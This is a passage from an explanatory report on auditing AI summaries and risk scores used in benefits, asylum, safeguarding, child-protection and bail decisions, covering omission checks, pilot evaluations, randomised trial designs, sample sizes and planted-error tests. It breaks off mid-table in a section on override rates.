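The summary kept only two of the five facts, so its recall is 40%. Many checks instead measure precision, by looking in the file for support for each sentence of the summary. Precision is 100% here because the summary added nothing that isn't in the file.

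Two people should draw up the list separately, since they may disagree about which facts are material. The auditor should report which facts the summaries drop, because an average score gives a missing payslip the same weight as the missing letter. Claimants can help too, because they know what they told the office and may notice what is missing.

Software can check some of this on a larger scale. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or old language models summarise 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled the tone of each interview and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and fewer than 1% of summaries changed the label from positive to negative or the reverse.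 The summaries also tended to resemble the beginning of an interview more than its middle or end. Some of the changes in tone may be labelling mistakes, and the software could not test whether a missing passage mattered.

### Omissions that depend on who the person is

A summary can also treat groups differently without containing anything false. Rickman (2025) tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. He made a second version of each description with the person's gender swapped and had four models summarise both. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024, and the other two in 2019.

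Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Gemma's summaries used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. In one pair of summaries, the man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma more often described men as having "complex" needs or histories, and women as coping "despite" their impairments.

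A difference like this could mean the model invented illnesses for men or omitted them for women. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and counted any that were absent from the original record. He found only 18 in almost 1.6 million checks across all four models, so Gemma's gender differences came mainly from omissions.

Rickman also tested his measuring tools, which is worth copying. He ran the original records through three programs that score a text's tone, and discarded one because it gave different scores to descriptions that differed only in gender. Without this test, he could have blamed the summaries for the program's bias.

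The average differences are modest, and Rickman chose the example pairs to illustrate them. The records were no longer than 500 words, while a real care file can cover decades. He argues that a care manager who reads about a man's "complex medical history" may act faster than one who reads that a woman with the same needs lives in a town house. That is plausible, but he did not give the summaries to care managers, so the study measures the summaries' fidelity, not their effect on decisions.

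### Comparing the decisions

To measure that effect, an auditor can randomly divide reviewers into groups and give each group a different version of the same case. Suppose 400 officers from several benefits offices decide the claim above in the usual time. Loan repayments don't count as income, so the right decision is to leave the award unchanged.

| What the officers receive | Officers who wrongly reduce the award |
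|---|---|
| The file only | 20 of 100 |
| The file and the original summary | 50 of 100 |
| The file and a complete summary that opens with the payments | 35 of 100 |
| The file and a complete summary that opens with the loan | 10 of 100 |

The original summary leads 30 more officers in every hundred to the wrong decision, although all of them had the letter. Of the two complete summaries, the one that puts the payments first leads 25 more officers to reduce the award. Only comparing decisions could reveal this difference, because both summaries contain the same five facts and would get the same fidelity score.

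Officers given the summary that opens with the loan also do better than those given only the file, perhaps because some officers with only the file don't read as far as the letter, so a good summary can improve decisions. But the same wording might help a claimant who had invented a loan, so the test should include claims that officers ought to reduce. It should also cover many different claims, because the result for one may not apply to another.

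### What experiments with readers have found

Recent experiments support the idea that order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to rate four products sold on Amazon. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and a selection of actual reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews and half saw it after.

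For someone with an average starting opinion, the summary shifted the rating by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, though this may be partly because the product descriptions had already given people a good opinion. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

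That last result is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that reading the original material can correct a first impression. But people have to read it, and the reviews in the experiment were far shorter than a case file. Participants also consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary had sometimes influenced them more. An auditor who only asked them what had shaped their opinion would have underestimated the summary's effect.

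*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger experiment, in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four debated public issues. People who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support, compared with people who saw no summary. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to intended behaviour or policy support.

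Neither experiment involved caseworkers, who have training and must give reasons for their decisions. Wang and colleagues also made their summaries by reversing the judgments in real ones, so half of the summaries contradicted the reviews people saw. An agency therefore can't use the size of these effects to predict how much an accurate summary would change a benefits or asylum decision. But it could easily test the effect of order by having some officers open the summary only after reading the file.

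### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office tested AI summaries on real asylum cases in 2024. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (April 2025) covers two eight-week phases in the same two offices. In May and June, 60 decision-makers had the tool and 15 did not. In September and October, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both phases, the groups logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

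Staff in the test group reviewed each transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The Home Office also checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar proportion passed in both. None of the recorded reasons for failing a decision related to the tool. In 11 interviews after the second phase, no user felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality".

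A separate pilot tested Asylum Policy Search, a chat tool that finds and summarises official information about applicants' countries. Fifty decision-makers with the tool logged 270 cases, and 30 without it logged 214. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and the Home Office again found no sign of an effect on quality.

### Was decision quality really unaffected?

The pilot of the summarisation tool was too small to support that conclusion. Even if the Home Office had checked all 334 and 95 decisions, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 16 percentage points, assuming that about half of decisions pass. If 50% passed without the tool, the rate with it would have had to fall to about 34% or rise to about 66%. The pilot would probably have missed a ten-point fall, which would mean 1,000 more substandard decisions in every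 10,000.

A pass rate near 50% is realistic. The borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), found that 51% of routinely sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025. Most of the unsatisfactory decisions still had the right outcome. Assessors judged that only 7% of decisions had outcomes that were probably wrong or involved serious failures in areas such as safeguarding.

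The Home Office did not publish the size of the dip-sample. If it checked 50 decisions from each group, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another, so the smallest difference it could have reliably detected was probably larger still. The Home Office also did not report whether it assigned staff to the groups at random.

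The quality scores may also be unreliable. The Home Office has senior caseworkers check the work of the specialists who assess decisions, and Tuckett found that only 28% of these checks were satisfactory in the year to March 2025. If assessors often make mistakes, and make them equally in both groups, a real difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. Assessors will also find it hard to tell whether a summary caused a poor decision, since the file seldom shows why an officer missed a fact.

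The screening of summaries is a more serious problem. Technical specialists read every summary before staff could use it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Staff then handled those cases in the usual way. This sensibly protected applicants, but it also removed the summaries most likely to mislead staff, so the pilot tested the tool together with a specialist who checked all its work. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that opposes the tools, points out that nobody outside knows how the errors were distributed by nationality, language or complexity.

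The Home Office could still test the removed summaries without putting any applicant at risk. It could give them to decision-makers in a training exercise on closed cases, and compare their results with those of colleagues who had only the transcripts.

The interviews are weak evidence as well. Wang and colleagues' participants often underestimated how much a summary had influenced them, and asylum staff might do the same. Only 26 people answered the pilot's survey, so the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were about six people. Critics of the tool sometimes give this figure too much weight. The Home Office left out the second-phase survey because only six people had responded to it.

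The Home Office acknowledged many of these limits. It warned that the pilots were small and could only indicate what a full rollout might look like, that the two offices might not represent the others, and that its methods relied on self-reporting. There were too few cases to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring its accuracy and use, and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards. Given these caveats, it would have been accurate to say that the pilot found no large effect on decision quality, but not that the tool had no effect.

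### From pilot to rollout

In a written answer to Parliament on 20 April (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026), the minister Alex Norris gave the pilot's figures when asked about error rates, and said the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use. In a second answer on 28 April (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026), he said it had gone into use on 27 April. The policy search tool had been available to all asylum decision-makers since July 2025.

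Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the initial check. The specialists rechecked 56 of the summaries, and 30 failed again, which is 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group says both rates are significantly higher than the 9% in the pilot.

The standard for failing a summary has changed, so the comparison is not like for like. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the current rule from a freedom of information response. A summary now fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, including whether it left out the most important facts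 from the interview, but a low relevance score alone does not fail it.

The summary of the benefits claim could pass under the current rule because all its statements are consistent with the file and an officer might find it a useful introduction to the case. A specialist who noticed the missing letter could still judge the summary not useful, but the rule doesn't require them to.

Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of summaries. That figure is a rough estimate, because it divides the 203 checks by an estimated 70,000 cases, and the Home Office has not published the number of summaries. The percentage matters less than whether the Home Office chose the 203 at random and whether it would count a serious omission as a failure. A random sample of 203 can estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, whether there are 10,000 summaries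 or 70,000.

### Reading the transcript and the summary

Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that staff don't have to verify the AI's output against the original material. Both statements can be true, because someone can read every page of a transcript without comparing it with the summary. The lack of page references in the pilot's summaries would also have made the comparison slower.

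The time saved is in some tension with the duty to read everything. A summary could save time by helping staff find their way around a long transcript or refresh their memory of an interview, but the saving could equally come from skimming. Illingworth therefore goes a little too far in arguing that, because staff saved the 23 minutes while reviewing transcripts, the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The Home Office could find out where the saving comes from by recording how long staff spend on each part of the transcript, with and without a summary.

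Applicants can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary. In an August 2026 letter that Illingworth quotes, Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, wrote that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim". The people best placed to notice an omission therefore can't point it out to the Home Office.

In Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (March 2026), three barristers argued that this secrecy is probably unlawful. They also criticised the Home Office for not adequately assessing how the tools affect the quality of decisions. They warned that the tools may "filter out" crucial information, so that a decision-maker who relies on a summary fails to consider relevant evidence, as EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports. They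 concluded that applicants have a common law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and to see the summaries. Open Rights Group opposes the tools, and the opinion it commissioned is not a court ruling.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that the Home Office had no plans for an independent audit. The borders inspector has asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that the tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information, and that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

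### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides whether to bar people in Britain from working with children or vulnerable adults, also uses AI summaries. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the transparency record that the DBS published for its tool in October 2026. When an employer or other body refers someone through the online portal, the tool reads the evidence and writes a summary, with a citation for each point. The system attaches the summary when a caseworker first opens the referral. About 16 caseworkers use the tool for the initial assessment of some 1,200 referrals a month, and they make all the decisions.

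The citations are an improvement on the Home Office's pilot, because a caseworker can quickly check where a statement came from. But they can't point anyone to a fact the summary leaves out. The DBS also uses software to check that each answer follows from the evidence the tool has retrieved and doesn't introduce unsupported information. As Illingworth points out, a summary could pass those checks even if the tool had failed to retrieve an important page. Of the errors the fidelity test covers, the software checks for added and altered facts but not dropped ones.

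The DBS lists omissions and excessive reliance on the summaries among the risks. Its safeguards include training, management oversight, checks on a sample of cases and a requirement that caseworkers review the source material. The DBS would have to measure whether caseworkers review that material as carefully when they also have a summary.

It tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if it found no serious omissions in the 140 real cases, the rule of three means that up to about 2% of summaries could still contain one, which would affect up to about 26 referrals a month.

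The consequences of a misleading summary depend on which way it misleads. If the DBS intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they have a chance to correct a mistake. If a summary leaves out a serious allegation and the caseworker closes the referral, nobody is sent the information or asked to respond. An auditor should therefore take a random sample of the referrals closed at this stage and have experienced caseworkers read the full evidence without the summary.

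## Running an experiment on the human decision

Re-reading closed referrals could show the DBS which allegations its caseworkers missed, but not whether they would have caught them without the summary. To find that out, an auditor has to switch the AI's help on and off at random while people decide cases, and compare the results. The auditor first has to decide what to randomise:

| Randomise by | Main advantage | Main problem |
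|---|---|---|
| Case | The same officers decide both groups, so the trial needs the fewest cases | Officers divide their time, and carry lessons, between the groups |
| Reviewer | Each officer works in one way throughout | Some officers are stricter than others, so the trial needs many of them |
| Day | Every case in a day's queue gets the same treatment | Unfinished cases and lessons carry over to the next day |
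| Office | Queues and staff stay separate | There are few offices, and they differ |

If the invented benefits office showed AI summaries for a random half of its 1,000 selected claims, the same officers would decide both halves in the same month. A strict officer would be equally strict with both, so differences between officers would largely cancel out.

Randomising by reviewer means officers don't have to switch between working with and without the tool, but those who have it can still influence colleagues who don't. In the Home Office's asylum pilots, staff with and without the AI tools worked in the same two offices. Randomising by day suits a tool that reorders a queue, as in the LungIMPACT trial of chest X-rays. Randomising by office keeps the two groups almost entirely separate, but with only four offices, one unusual office can determine the result. The Houston stroke trial reduced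 that problem by staggering the tool's launch across sites.

If people come back, as benefit claimants do, it often makes sense to randomise by person or household. Otherwise someone who claims twice could end up in both groups.

### When cases affect one another

Randomising by case works only if the treatment of one case does not affect the others. This condition fails when cases compete for the same officer's time.

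Suppose an officer has 400 minutes to review 20 claims. She normally spends 20 minutes on each and catches 90% of the errors. In a trial, the AI adds a warning to 10 of the claims. She spends 30 minutes on each of those and 10 minutes on each of the others, and catches 95% of the errors in the claims with warnings and 75% in the rest. The measured effect of warnings would be a 20 percentage point increase in detection, but 15 of those points come from her catching fewer errors in the claims without warnings. If all 20 claims had a warning, she would be back to 20 minutes each and might catch no more errors than before.

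Spillover usually makes the trial understate what the AI contributed. If the AI summaries repeatedly flag undeclared rent, officers may start looking for rent in every claim, including those without a summary, and decisions then improve in both groups. An auditor can look for this by checking whether decisions on the claims without summaries changed after the trial began, ideally comparing them with decisions by officers who took no part in it.

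### How the assignment changes reviewers

Even if officers learn nothing from the AI, the share of cases on which they see its output may affect how much they rely on it. Raji and Liu built this possibility into a mathematical model of judges who see a risk score in some of their cases. They define responsiveness as the probability that a judge follows the score when it implies a different decision from the one the judge would have made. Most earlier research treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge, but in their model it also depends on the experiment.

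They consider three ways this could happen. Judges who see the score more often may use it more, because people like to decide cases consistently. Judges who see many high-risk warnings may run out of capacity to act on them. And judges who see that the score is sometimes wrong may stop trusting it.

To illustrate the effect of exposure, suppose a judge's responsiveness is 30% plus 0.4 times the share of cases that come with a score, and that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. In a trial that shows the score in half of each judge's cases, responsiveness is 50%, and the score raises detention by 10 points. Once the court adopts the score for every case, responsiveness is 70% and the effect is 14 points. The trial accurately measures the score's effect when half of cases have one, but underestimates the effect of adopting it for every case.

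If judges can act on only so many warnings, the trial instead overstates the effect. Judges in the trial see half the warnings they would see after a full launch, so they can act on a larger share of them.

Raji and Liu also simulated these effects with data from a Wisconsin trial that had a single judge. Changing how much each simulated judge was exposed to the score altered the estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The judges' responses were built into the simulation, so this shows how much exposure could matter, not that real judges respond this way. The original researchers had tested for spillover and found none, but their test looked at the order of the cases. Raji and Liu point out that reordering cases leaves a judge's average exposure unchanged, so the test could not have detected spillover from that exposure.

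The paper compares the half-and-half design with one in which one judge always sees the score and another never does. The second design works in the model because the two judges are identical. With two real judges, nobody could separate the effect of the score from the difference between the judges.

A larger agency could randomise both officers and claims. Of 30 officers, 10 might never see the AI output, 10 might see it for a random half of their claims, and 10 might always see it. The agency could measure spillover by comparing the claims the middle group decides without the output against those of officers who never see it. It could measure the effect of greater exposure by comparing the claims the middle group decides with the output against those of officers who always see it.

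### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose officers at a smaller office make an adverse decision, such as cutting an award, in 25% of claims. The auditor wants to know whether AI summaries raise that to 30%. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 25% and 30%, n is about 1,250. At 20 claims a day, the office would need 125 working days, or about six months, to fill both groups.

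If the office randomises by day, it needs more. Decisions made on the same day tend to resemble one another, perhaps because the same officers are on duty, so 20 claims from one day carry less information than 20 from different days. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases in each day and ρ is the correlation between decisions made on the same day. With 20 cases and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.38, and each group needs about 1,725 cases. The trial now takes about 173 working days instead of 125. That is a modest price if randomising by day prevents claims from competing for time.

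Randomising by reviewer can require far more claims. If decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.05 and each officer decides 125 claims, the trial needs 7.2 times as many claims as it would if all decisions were independent. Each group then needs 9,000 claims and 72 officers. Extending the trial hardly helps, because even with unlimited claims per officer, each group would need more than 60 officers. A small office could instead have each officer work with the AI in some weeks and without it in others, in random order, but officers would carry what they learned in one week into the next.

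All these figures are for a 5-point change. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases.

### A risk score in child protection

The field experiment in *Better Together?* (latest version February 2026) shows that a trial can reveal things decision records can't. Grimon and Mills ran it for 17 months in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports of possible abuse or neglect and chose which families to investigate. For a random half of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years.

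The score used a family's history with social services but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Nobody had to consult it, and it did not recommend a decision. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

Grimon and Mills randomised by household, and a child stayed in the same group if someone reported the family again. In an earlier trial elsewhere, researchers had randomised by team and day. Families who were reported again in that trial could switch groups, which made long-term outcomes harder to compare.

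Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated about 30% of referrals. Seeing the score did not change that rate or lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. An auditor who looked only at these figures might have concluded that the tool had no influence.

In hospital records, however, children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer admissions for injuries. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a result that was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). All six kinds became less frequent, though none of the changes was significant at the 5% level by itself.

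This seems to be because teams with the score investigated different children. Among the children they chose not to investigate, later harm was lower than when teams lacked the score, which suggests that they were better at leaving out children who were safe. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of investigated cases when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't.

### Why the outcome came from outside the agency

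The agency's own records would have been a poor measure of whether children were safer. Foster care placement partly results from the decision under study and is also what the score was trained to predict. A new report to the hotline depends on who notices a family and decides to call. The trial found no significant change in foster care placements or new reports. Reports from police, which tend to be more reliable, appeared to fall by 12.5%, while those from teachers and other education staff appeared to rise by 7.6%, but both changes could easily be due to chance.

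Hospitals recorded injuries whether or not a social worker had visited the family, so Grimon and Mills had outcomes even for children whom teams did not investigate. An audit of completed investigations would lack those outcomes. Their hospital records covered the whole state, so a family that moved to another county stayed in the data.

Hospital visits are still an indirect measure of abuse, because many injuries are accidental and some abused children never see a doctor. Families might also avoid hospitals if they fear an investigation, but the total number of hospital visits did not fall significantly.

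### What the discussion notes added

The 73% figure comes from notes that teams took during their discussions. The notes also showed that some overflow meetings had never used the tool, so Grimon and Mills excluded 544 children whose cases went to those meetings. After this exclusion, an earlier draft's marginally significant result on how scores affected investigations disappeared.

To see whether the score changed what teams discussed, the researchers trained a model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether a team had access to the score. The predictions had an AUC of about 0.55, only slightly better than chance. The researchers also counted words they expected teams to use more often when they had the score. The share of cases in which teams mentioned siblings or custody was 4.1 percentage points higher with the score, and the share in which they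 used words about time, such as "prior" and "new", was 4.3 points higher.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could think about how the new allegation fitted into it. Consistent with this, the reduction in harm was concentrated in cases where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the notes varied in detail, and what someone typed may not be what persuaded the team.

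### Results for different groups

The estimates suggest that the score reduced gaps in harm by 50% to 80% for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which was due to a software error.

The largest difference in investigations was for Black children with below-median scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate them than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. This finding would be important if it held up, but only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23 children. The estimated 13-point fall in investigations across all Black children was imprecise. An agency that wants to know how a tool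 affects a small group needs to make the trial large enough to measure that effect, or pool results with other agencies.

### What the algorithm-only comparison assumes

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the family's history. To estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone, Grimon and Mills ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed it would have selected the top 30% for investigation.

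When the algorithm and the staff agreed about a child, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When staff had investigated and the algorithm would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. When only the algorithm would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation from the child's recorded harm. They applied the same benefit to every child and repeated the calculation with a range of values.

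These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because under them a visit is worthless if staff chose it but valuable if the algorithm did. They are acceptable for estimating the algorithm's best case, and staff who saw the score still matched that estimate. But the algorithm never saw the new allegation and was designed to inform a discussion, so a tool built to make the decision might do better.

### Comparing a person, an AI system and both together

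In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) offer a more general method for comparing decisions made by a person alone, a person with AI, and AI alone. They developed it for the Wisconsin trial, in which a judge either released defendants without a deposit or set cash bail. The judge saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random half of cases.

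A judge can make two kinds of mistake, which are releasing someone who then commits an offence and setting bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. The selective labels problem hides the second kind, and the method gets round this by using the randomisation. Suppose the results for 1,000 defendants in each group were:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 560 | 590 |
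| Released, new offence | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 260 |

Because people were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would commit no offence if released. With the score, the judge released 30 more of these people, and so must have set needless bail for 30 fewer. We can work out this change without knowing the total number given needless bail. The judge also made 10 more harmful releases, so the score reduced mistakes by 20 overall.

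That treats both mistakes as equally serious. If needless bail counts ℓ times as much as a harmful release, the change in the total cost is

(change in harmful releases) − ℓ × (change in harmless releases)

With ℓ = 1, this is 10 − 30 = −20, an improvement. If needless bail is a quarter as serious (ℓ = 1/4), it is 10 − 7.5 = +2.5, so the score has made matters worse. The result changes sign at ℓ = 1/3. An auditor can report that threshold and leave the choice of ℓ to whoever is responsible for the policy.

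The method can't give a single figure for how well the AI would do if it decided alone, because the records don't show who was right when the judge set bail and the AI recommended release. In Wisconsin this happened in 89 of the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a best and a worst case for the AI. The range is narrow if such disagreements are rare. The same calculation works for any system that can process the stored cases, including one that no judge has used.

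In interim data from 1,891 cases, showing the judge the score increased agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. Following the score alone would have meant setting needless bail significantly more often than the judge did. These results come from one judge, who may not be typical.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told defendants about the score and they behaved differently. It also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible, but this would not prevent the exposure effect that Raji and Liu describe.

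### Separating risk from benefit

A risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. It doesn't predict whether intervening would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose a framework that takes account of both. They divide defendants into four types:

| Type | If released | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
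| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |

A perfect risk score would be equally high for preventable and hopeless defendants, although bail prevents an arrest only for preventable ones. It would also be equally low for safe and backlash defendants, although bail is especially harmful to backlash defendants, perhaps by making them lose a job.

Suppose 40 in every 100 defendants in each of two groups would be rearrested if released. Bail would prevent 30 of those arrests in one group and 5 in the other. The risk is identical, but the case for bail is much stronger in the first group. Something similar may explain why the Colorado teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Many of those children had been investigated recently, and another investigation might have achieved little.

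Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because each defendant gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues instead estimate how well a whole set of decisions turned out, given how bad a policymaker considers bail, new arrests and regret over an unnecessary decision. This requires the strong assumption that the researchers have all the information that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. The assumption is plausible in the Utah trial they analysed, because judges there decided from written files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files. It would be much less plausible for a caseworker who had met the claimant.

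The Utah trial randomised by defendant, and the analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. Judges set cash bail against the score's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. Whether that was an improvement depended on how much weight was given to different harms. The more harm Imai and colleagues attributed to bail itself, the more often the decisions made with the score were better. For some combinations of weights, the data were not enough to determine which decisions were better.

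*Triage Score* provides a way to evaluate decisions, but not a finished score that a court could use. In a January 2026 talk, Imai and colleagues listed a trial of such a score as a next step. Meanwhile, an auditor can ask whether ranking cases by risk suits the ranking's purpose. The benefits office ranks claims by the chance of a serious error, but an officer's time may be better spent on errors that the office can still correct.

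### Asking for a decision before showing the AI output

An auditor can also see how the AI influences a single reviewer by asking for a provisional decision, then showing the AI output and asking for a final one. The auditor then has a record of every change of mind. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this a classic design in research on AI advice and uses it with a confidence rating at each step. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recommends counting how often people switch when the AI disagrees with their first choice.

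Writing down a first answer makes people less willing to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's suggestions from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its suggestions from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who first made a provisional diagnosis. The second group revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the ones that differed from the AI's. An auditor who counted only these revisions would underestimate how much the AI influences people who see its suggestions straight away. To measure that influence, the auditor should randomise whether reviewers make a provisional decision first, and compare the final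 decisions.

Making a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output is a safeguard with drawbacks as well as benefits. On findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small for a study of 19 people. If the rough figures held elsewhere, deciding first would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than a third of cases, though it could still be worthwhile below that rate if the AI's mistakes are the more harmful ones.

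Fogliato and colleagues were surprised to find that deciding before seeing the AI's output took no longer. That may not hold for a long case file. An officer who has to read 50 pages before seeing the summary loses most of the time it was meant to save, so an agency might ask for provisional decisions only in a random sample of cases. The method also can't measure the effect of selection, because a claim's arrival for review may already make the officer suspect it.

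Provisional decisions also create an ethical problem. If an officer first decides to pay a claim in full, then reads the AI summary and cuts the payment, the office has evidence that the summary may have lost the claimant money. It would be hard to justify using that evidence for research without reviewing the cut. A second officer should review such cases before the decision takes effect, and the claimant should be able to see both decisions on appeal. Managers should not use changes of mind to rate staff, or officers will learn not to change their decisions.

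### Planting known errors

Provisional decisions can show whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes only if someone knows which outputs are mistaken. An auditor can ensure this by planting mistakes. In the benefits office, the auditor could take a closed claim, delete any mention of an important letter from the AI summary while leaving the letter in the file, and put the claim back in the queue under a new name.

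Suppose the auditor plants 100 claims with faulty summaries and officers decide 80 of them correctly. The 95% interval for their success rate is 71% to 87%. The auditor also needs to give the same claims, without summaries, to other officers. If those officers get 95 right, the faulty summaries probably caused most of the first group's mistakes. If they also get 80 right, the claims themselves were difficult. The auditor should also plant some claims with accurate summaries, because otherwise an officer who distrusted every summary would score well.

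Planting too many errors can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In Raji and Liu's model, judges who see a tool make more mistakes rely on it less. If the AI's summaries normally contain a serious omission in 2% of claims and the auditor raises that to 10%, officers may start reading files more carefully than usual. The test would then overstate how well they supervise the AI. Planting 10 claims a month among 1,000 would raise the rate by only about one percentage point, but it would take ten months to plant 100.

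Like random checks, planted claims take the place of real ones. At the same 15% error rate, replacing 10 of the lowest-ranked selected claims means missing one or two real errors a month. That seems an acceptable loss for knowing whether human review works.

Planting a false summary in a live claim is much harder to defend, because a real person could lose money if the officer doesn't notice the error. Closed or invented claims avoid that risk, as long as the agency keeps them out of its payment system and official statistics. If the agency can't make invented claims convincing enough, it could use live ones, but only if someone who knows about the planted error checks every decision before it takes effect. Even then, the claimant might wait longer.

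The test also deceives staff. Officers should know in advance that some claims will be tests, though not which ones, and should find out afterwards what they missed. Managers should look at results for the whole office, not for individuals. If officers miss a fifth of the planted errors, they probably need better summaries or more time per claim, and punishing those who happened to get the test claims would provide neither.

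## Estimating influence from existing records

An agency that has never planted a claim or run a trial still has records of past decisions. To estimate the AI system's influence from these records, an auditor needs to know what reviewers would have decided without the system. The records usually don't show this, so the auditor has to find a comparison somewhere else.

### Override rates

An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the AI system's output. The override rate is easy to calculate if a system stores both the recommendation and the decision, but it is a poor measure of influence.

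Suppose the invented benefits office adds a tool that recommends suspending some payments, and officers follow 90% of its "suspend" recommendations. The influence of those recommendations is

Pr(suspended | officer saw the recommendation) − Pr(suspended | officer did not see it)

where both terms refer to the same cases. The records contain only the first term.

| Cases officers would have suspended anyway | Cases they suspended | Influence | Extra suspensions per 1,000 recommendations |
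|---|---|---|---|
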